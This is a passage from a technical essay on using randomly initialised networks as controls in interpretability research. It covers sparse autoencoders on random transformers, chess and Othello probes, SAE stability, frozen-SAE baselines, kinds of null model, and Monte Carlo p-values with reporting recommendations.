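The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It says that the scores are similar "in many settings", and that high average scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found learned computations. Heap and colleagues add that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing extra from trained networks. Their own entropy measurements, already included in the first version, would contradict such a claim, so the narrower conclusion about the scores fits the evidence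 better.

### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why an SAE might work well on a random network. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may strengthen or create such a structure.

The first explanation is exact for a layer without a nonlinear function. Suppose a long list of features **z**, most of them close to zero, combines into a shorter activation vector **x** = *D***z**. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into

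$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed from the columns of *D* to those of *WD*, but the features are the same and just as sparse. Heap and colleagues also passed a small dataset, with three sparse features represented in two dimensions, through a random two-layer ReLU network. When plotted, the inputs formed arms along the feature directions. The arms were still visible in the outputs, with fewer points between them than before.

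They tested the second explanation by comparing artificial data, made from 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at a time, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs could reconstruct the artificial data with much sparser activations than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer ReLU network. The network's outputs were therefore fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely, whether or not its inputs had sparse features.

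GloVe, a published set of word vectors, gave a similar result. The word vectors were only somewhat easier to rebuild than matching noise, and the margin was smaller than for the artificial data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to rebuild after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for transformers. Both could raise the reconstruction measures. Structure that a random network creates would raise the interpretability scores only if it follows the text in a way that can be described briefly. The many single-token units fit the first explanation better, since a token's identity is already in the input. The toy experiments cannot show that an SAE recovers the right features from a random network's output, because the researchers no longer know what those features are. They measured only how sparsely the SAE could rebuild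 the activations.

### Comparisons where training made a clear difference

Bricken and colleagues had already used a random network as a control in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its units responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to apparently arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would.

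The units Bricken and colleagues found look much like those in Heap and colleagues' random networks. The conclusions differ mainly because Bricken and colleagues inspected the units directly, while a unit for "file" counts as a success in an average score. Their inspection reveals more about the kind of unit, but it depends on the judgement of people who knew which network was random.

Bricken and colleagues also proposed evidence that doesn't depend on what activates a unit. An SAE learns only from activations, so it has no information about how later parts of the network use them. If increasing the activity of a unit that represents DNA sequences makes the model more likely to produce DNA sequences, the data alone cannot explain the effect. They tested this by removing units' contributions, fixing units at high values while the model wrote text, and listing the tokens each unit made more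 likely. The effects matched the units' interpretations.

Board games allow a more objective test because researchers know the true state of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello from lists of earlier moves. Although the lists don't include the positions of the pieces, the chess model predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the positions from its activations.

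They scored SAEs in two ways. Coverage takes each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and finds the SAE unit that best detects it. The score is an F1, which is high only if the unit is active in most positions where the fact is true and few where it isn't. Board reconstruction first selects units that are right at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games, then uses them to fill in the board in 1,000 new games. These were the best results for each network:

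| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even the random network's coverage scores are mostly what chance would produce. A unit that is always active gets an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a fact that is true in a fraction *p* of positions. Since a chessboard has at most 32 pieces and 768 combinations of piece and square, such a unit could average up to about 0.08. In Othello, where the board fills with only two kinds of disc, it could reach about 0.4.

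Training made a large difference here because a single token can't reveal the facts being tested. For example, whether a knight is still on f3 depends on the moves since it arrived. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their SAEs' scores depend on structure the models have learned. They don't report a linear probe on the random networks, so it's unclear whether the random activations lacked readable information about the board or had it in a form that an SAE misses. The method also requires a list of relevant facts, which nobody has for ordinary language.

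### Units that come back when the SAE is retrained

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a measure that separates trained from random networks without such a list. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They count a unit as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE has a unit whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original unit's direction. They call a unit stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

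For the trained GPT-2, about 52% of the 16,384 units were stable and 10% were unstable. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share was far smaller and unstable units dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Detection scores for the random network's units could still be high. An SAE on a random network can therefore have units that a language model explains well but that mostly disappear when the SAE is retrained.

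This is slightly surprising if the random network's units stand for single tokens, since the same tokens are available to every SAE. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of units in each SAE, so each SAE would have to leave some tokens out or combine several in one unit. Which tokens it omits or combines could depend on its starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this, but they found a related pattern in the trained network, where explanations of unstable units mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

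Unstable units may still reflect something real. In the trained network, the unstable units of different SAEs occupied much the same part of activation space, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several sets of directions can describe this part equally well. Training the SAE for longer reduced the share of unstable units, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

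### Randomising the SAE and keeping the language model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead fixed part of the SAE at random values. Their results therefore concern what an SAE learns from a trained model's activations, and cannot show how much the language model has learned.

The first experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible, but the other three recovered almost none while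 still explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

On real activations, mainly from the middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In a **frozen decoder**, the directions of the SAE units stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
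- In a **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine what activates each unit stay random. The SAE can still learn how strong the signal must be to activate a unit, and what each unit contributes to the reconstruction.
- In a **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at predicting which passages activate a unit. Sparse probing trains a linear probe on the single SAE unit that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. Guessing would score 0.5 on both of these tests.

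Causal editing tests whether editing SAE units can change one fact without disturbing others. The experimenter replaces some of the units' activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The language model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

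No single restricted SAE produced all three of these results. The table gives the figures for one SAE design, called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active units over a whole batch of tokens:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one unit | Sparse probing, five units | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
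| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing but does much worse on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but falls behind on probing. The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the data, because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations.

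Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but their own significance tests seem to support a weaker claim. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one unit and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a modest difference. Some of the ties are also weak evidence that the baselines match full training. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for causal editing, which is about what an edit that changed nothing would score.

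The restricted SAEs also learn a great deal. With 73,728 units and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, a frozen decoder leaves about 170 million encoder weights free to train. The soft-frozen decoder can also turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, because it only has to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction. If **r** is the starting direction and **t** is any direction perpendicular to it, then 0.8**r** + 0.6**t** satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with **t**. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but they can still reach about 0.6.

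Tightening the restriction tests how much this freedom matters. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still permits a lean of 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. The scores for sparse probing and causal editing fell less, from 0.659 to 0.637 and from 0.728 to 0.681, so these two measures evidently depend little on the exact directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse probing benefits from the large number of units, because some of the tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance.

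They present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and propose requiring new designs to clearly beat the restricted versions. Their soft-frozen baseline came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, most of its directions had hardly moved from where they started, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

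In a smaller experiment on CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with fully random ones that had Kaiming-initialised weights. They chose units that were active less than 0.1% of the time and looked at pictures that activated them to different degrees. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the random ones did, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers give only example pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how often a trained SAE's units are clearer.

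## When a random network is a valid control

Researchers often take it as a bad sign when an interpretability method gives a random network about the same score as a trained one. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. Evidence of learned structure should disappear when the learning does.
2. A random network has no learned structure.
3. The random network matches the trained one in every other respect.
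4. Therefore, if both networks get the same score, the score is not evidence of learned structure.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but it concerns only the inference from a score to a claim about learning. The method may still describe both networks correctly, and the trained network may have learned something that the score doesn't measure.

### Correct descriptions that training doesn't change

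Adebayo and colleagues use a function of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, to explain the reason for randomisation tests. The gradient map for this function is the pair of weights, so changing the weights should change the map, though not necessarily by much. If training produced the weights 2 and 0.1 and a random draw gave 1.9 and 0.2, correct maps for the two functions would be nearly identical.

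A method can easily extract the same summary from a trained network and a random one, even though their millions of weights differ. In the handwritten digits that Yona and Greenfeld discuss, for example, a correct saliency map may highlight the digit for either network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* similarly allows that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation that random layers perform on sparse input.

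Whether a random network is the right control therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a linear probe can read the verb's tense from layer 10, it concerns the network as it is now, and it could be true of a random network too. Showing that training made the tense easier to read requires comparing the trained network with a random one.

Equal scores can also have different causes. A trained network might discard most of a sentence's wording but keep its tense, while a random network preserves the wording and the probe learns to infer the tense from it. The two probes could be equally accurate even though only one network has learned anything about tense.

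### Random networks with learned parts

Many networks described as "random" still use something learned in training. The random encoders that Conneau and colleagues tested took trained word vectors as input, and the controls in the Pythia map experiment kept trained embeddings that already contained much of the map. Randomising an image network from the top layer down leaves its lower layers trained until the last steps. This is one reason Binder and colleagues object to using this procedure to rank attribution methods.

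Parra (2026) notes in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* that even a completely reinitialised language model usually still uses a learned tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers typically keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the random network's input already reflects which strings of letters are frequent.

Parra trained 25 models with the GPT-2 architecture and the same tokenizer, five each on children's stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. A regression predicted people's brain responses to English sentences from the models' activations. On one set of 243 sentences, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.122 for the models trained on stories and 0.069 for those trained on code. The stories gave a clear advantage over code on only two of the four benchmarks. Models with random weights reached 0.064 on the same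 243 sentences, so training on code had added almost nothing. Comparing the code models' score with zero instead might suggest that code and language share some abstract structure. Parra describes the random networks as a matched reference, not a chance level.

A random network is generally harder to outperform if it keeps some learned parts. If the trained network still clearly scores higher, that is evidence that its other parts contribute something. A tie is less informative, because the learned parts that both networks share may account for most of the score.

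### Differences other than learning

Training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights. This may be why re-randomised networks with trained weight sizes came closest to the trained model in the SAE experiments. Some of the difference between a trained network and its initialisation may therefore have little to do with what it has learned about language.

Without normalisation layers, a random control may not be able to match both the weight sizes and the signal size of a trained network. Training adjusts each layer's weights to the activations it receives, so a trained network can have a steady signal at weight sizes that would make a random network's signal explode. Suppose training leaves the weights of a 30-layer ReLU network 1.2 times as large as the He rule prescribes. If a researcher replaces them with independent random weights of the same size, the signal grows about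 240-fold. Using the He rule instead keeps the signal steady but changes the weight sizes.

Random ReLU layers also bring the activations for different inputs closer together, more so with depth, and training may partly reverse this. A probe could then do better on the trained network because its activations vary more, even if the network learned nothing about the property being probed.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared a network wired like a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain, with a randomly wired one. The connectome-based network seemed to perform better at first, but its advantage shrank to almost nothing once both networks started from shared random weights and the random wiring preserved each unit's number of connections.

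### Baselines that are too hard or too easy to beat

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a ten-layer ReLU network has learned to represent the tilt of handwritten digits. A linear probe predicts the tilt from the last layer's activations. Its score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in tilt that it explains. For simplicity, assume all the readable information about tilt lies along one direction, along which the activations have a standard deviation of *s*.

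The probe minimises its mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda v^2$ on its weight *v*. If a probe without the penalty would score $R_0^2$, the penalised one scores

$$R^2 = R_0^2\left[1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2+\lambda}\right)^2\right].$$

Let λ be 0.01. The trained network has an $R_0^2$ of 0.70, and a random network drawn by the He rule has 0.65. Both have *s* = 1. Dividing all the random network's weights by √2 turns it into a Xavier network. With zero biases, this makes the activations after ten layers 32 times smaller and changes nothing else.

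| Network | Standard deviation *s* | Score on raw activations | Score after rescaling each unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Random, He rule | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random, Xavier rule | 1/32 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

On raw activations, the trained network leads the Xavier network by 0.59 and the He network by 0.05. The two random networks contain the same information, so most of the larger lead comes from the penalty and disappears with rescaling. Rescaling would not help if rounding had already erased the differences between digits, as can happen in a deep network with PyTorch's default weights and biases.

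A researcher who uses the He network as the control can make the opposite mistake and conclude, from a lead of 0.05, that the trained network learned almost nothing about digits. The probe tested only tilt, and a perfect score would have been just 0.35 higher than the random network's. The random network scores far above zero because tilt is easy to read from the pixels and the random layers preserve much of that information.

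The choice of baseline made a similar difference for brain-wave recordings (EEG). *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested REVE, a network pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. A probe on REVE detected seizures in 23 patients with an AUROC of 0.793, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Baseline for seizure detection | AUROC | REVE's lead |
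| --- | --- | --- |
| Random features of the raw signal | 0.505 | 0.288 |
| REVE with fully random weights | 0.691 | 0.102 |
| Decision trees on hand-designed features | 0.739 | 0.054 |

The confidence interval for the smallest lead included zero. Someone who had tried only random features of the raw signal would have credited pretraining with nearly all of REVE's performance.

On another task, distinguishing healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, REVE scored higher with random weights (0.667) than with pretrained ones (0.570). Pretraining had apparently made the relevant differences harder for the probe to detect. REVE could still have learned a great deal about other features of the recordings, so a trained network's lead over a random one should not be taken as a measure of how much it learned.

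### What each control can show

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports that the choice of null model was one of its most consequential decisions. The controls below differ in what they keep from the trained network or the original experiment.

| Control | What it keeps | What a clearly higher original score would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
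| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and starting weight distribution | Training raised the score, perhaps only by changing weight sizes |
| Norm-matched re-randomisation | Architecture and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the trained weights matters, not only their size |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | Everything training put into the embeddings | The trained blocks contribute something, if only by preserving information better |
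| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All distances and angles | The result depends on individual units |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the probe | The probe found a real relation between activations and labels |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture, data and some training | Later training raised the score |
| Raw input or embeddings | The information available before the network's layers | The layers made the property easier to read |

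A random rotation of a layer is a useful control for claims about single units. If a researcher reports that one unit detects dogs, but units of the rotated layer detect dogs just as well, the original unit isn't special. This control doesn't help with linear probes, which get the same score with or without the rotation.

Shuffled-label controls can also give false reassurance. In Zare's study, linear probes on all five pretrained networks perfectly separated recordings from two EEG collections. Shuffling the labels brought the average AUROC close to chance, between 0.488 and 0.506. The relation between the networks' features and the labels was therefore real, but it may have come from differences in equipment, patients or processing. A random network might preserve those differences too.

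An early checkpoint has already learned something, so if the final model does no better, the learning may have happened quickly. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 with brain recordings at six points between 0 and 200,000 training steps, and did the same for separate models trained on datasets of different sizes. Training on about 100 million words was enough to bring the match close to its maximum. A researcher who compared the final model only with a checkpoint past that point could wrongly conclude that training had no effect.

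A different kind of control changes the weights without changing what the network does. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) had the language model Claude read networks' weights and say what task they performed. For this control, the study reordered the units in each hidden layer and rearranged the connections to match. The outputs stayed the same to within 0.00001, so a correct reading should have stayed the same too. When the weights were random, the correct answer was that the network was untrained, which the prompt always allowed as an answer. A method should pass both tests, because passing only one could mean that its readings always change or never change.

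Researchers can also require a result to beat several controls at once. The strictest check in the study of biological models takes the 95th percentile of scores from each type of null model and compares the real result with the highest of them. This prevents researchers from picking the easiest baseline afterwards. If the result fails, readers need the separate comparisons to see which type of null model could explain it.

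### Testing against 20 random networks

Random networks differ from one another, so a comparison with just one could be lucky or unlucky. A Monte Carlo test uses many. The researcher draws *B* random networks, applies the same method to each, and counts the number *b* that score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. With *B* = 20 random networks there are 21 scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the trained network would beat all the others by chance with probability 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to meet the usual 5% threshold.

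*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why *b*/*B*, the observed share of random networks that did at least as well, is the wrong p-value. With 20 random networks, *b*/*B* is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1. This happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, so a test at the 5% level has a real error rate of 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the corrected formula, (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1), is an ordinary proportion if the original data count as one of the random arrangements.

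The error gets worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random rearrangements of the data. Even if none of the genes has an effect, about 30 will have a *b*/*B* of zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple tests.

Interpretability studies often test every layer. For 12 layers and an overall error rate of 5%, the simplest correction requires a *p* of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. Scoring each network only by its best layer requires fewer random networks because there is just one test, but it can't show which layers benefit from training.

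In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) use the same p-value formula to test which parts of an input matter to a prediction. They replace each part with random alternatives instead of randomising the network. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

A result above the 5% threshold doesn't show that the network learned nothing. Suppose the random networks' scores follow a bell curve and the trained network's score is two standard deviations above their average. Each random network has a 2.3% chance of matching it, so the chance that none of the 20 does is 63%, and the test would miss this difference 37% of the time. It would miss a difference of one standard deviation 97% of the time, and drawing more random networks wouldn't help, because 16% of them score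 that high. A larger test set or several trained copies could help by reducing the noise.

Parra's study had only three random networks. On both benchmarks where training on stories had a clear advantage over training on code, all five story-trained models beat all three random networks. But the average difference was not significant after correction for 12 tests (*p* = 0.145), largely because three networks give a poor estimate of how much random networks vary.

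A small p-value doesn't make a badly chosen baseline valid either. In the tilt example, testing the raw activations against 1,000 Xavier networks would probably give a *p* of 0.001, although nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the weights.

### Whether reinitialisation removes every artefact

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this Monte Carlo test and states that with full weight reinitialisation "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". This claim is too strong, because the paper's own formula limits the rate of false positives but doesn't reduce it to zero. If a researcher tests all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 against 20 random networks, and training has made no difference to any head, about seven heads will still score higher than all 20 random networks by chance. Chance also produced the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, because the standard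 analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. A properly corrected test will rarely let an artefact through, if "artefact" means an explanation that random networks support equally well. Other errors can remain, such as wrongly crediting an explanation because the weights changed size. The paper calls removing dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar".

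It also gives an example of an error that no comparison with random networks could fix. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 shows that B alone is not the full explanation, because the network outputs 1 where B alone would give 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. In larger networks, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

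The paper considers several objections to relying so heavily on statistics. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but many of the improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. Others think a network implements one true algorithm, and still others would choose the simplest explanation. Both groups still need evidence that separates the candidate explanations, and simplicity can't do this in the example because A alone is exactly as simple as B alone. Others treat explanations as descriptive statistics. The paper accepts this for claims about what a probe can read, but not for claims that a component carries out a step, which require interventions.

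The pragmatic objection is harder to answer. An engineer who uses a probe to find personal data in text cares whether it works, not whether training created the feature it relies on. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also mislead without a null model. That is true, but the natural null model is then the best simpler alternative, such as a classifier that works directly on the text. If a probe on a random network's activations worked equally well, the engineer could use that instead.

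The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. This seems sensible as long as nobody later presents the results as confirmed.

### What a study should report

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the main weakness of interpretability research is a lack of specific, falsifiable hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the lack of standard baselines and stress tests as an unsolved problem. A study that claims a network has learned something should therefore state, ideally before running the experiment, which null model it will use and what result would count against the claim.

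Calling that null model "untrained" does not fully describe it, because untrained networks can be initialised in different ways. *Same Fix, Different Weights* specifies that its untrained networks used PyTorch's default initialisation and, in one experiment, also the scheme from which training had started, with orthogonal weight matrices and zero biases. Hosseini and colleagues built a second untrained GPT-2 to test whether the initialisation affected its match with the brain. They drew all its weights, including those of the layer normalisation, from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Normalisation weights usually start at 1, so this makes the typical signal entering each block about 50 times smaller. As a result, the blocks in the two untrained versions add very different amounts to the residual stream.

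A full description of a random network gives the distribution and variance of the weights in each type of layer, and whether the variance depends on fan-in or fan-out. It also gives the biases, the normalisation parameters, any trained parts that remain, and the software version or saved checkpoint. The study should report the typical size of the activations at the layer it tests and the cosine similarity between different inputs, so that readers can see whether the baseline has collapsed. For the same reason, it should report the numerical precision, any rescaling, the probe's penalty and the amount of training data.

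The results should include the spread of scores across random networks, the score on the raw input or embeddings, and the number of layers, units or properties tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks for the uncertainty of each result, the alternative explanations that haven't been ruled out, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Most of this takes little compute for probes, because the trained network doesn't need retraining and a random one only has to process the inputs. It takes more for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE.

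For the tilt probe, the researcher could report in a few lines that they drew 100 random networks with Gaussian weights of variance 2/*n* and zero biases, and rescaled every unit before training the probe. The trained network scored 0.70, while the random ones averaged 0.65 and none exceeded 0.68, so *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. If a probe on the pixels scored 0.60, readers could see that the random layers made tilt somewhat easier to read, and that training improved the score by about the same amount.
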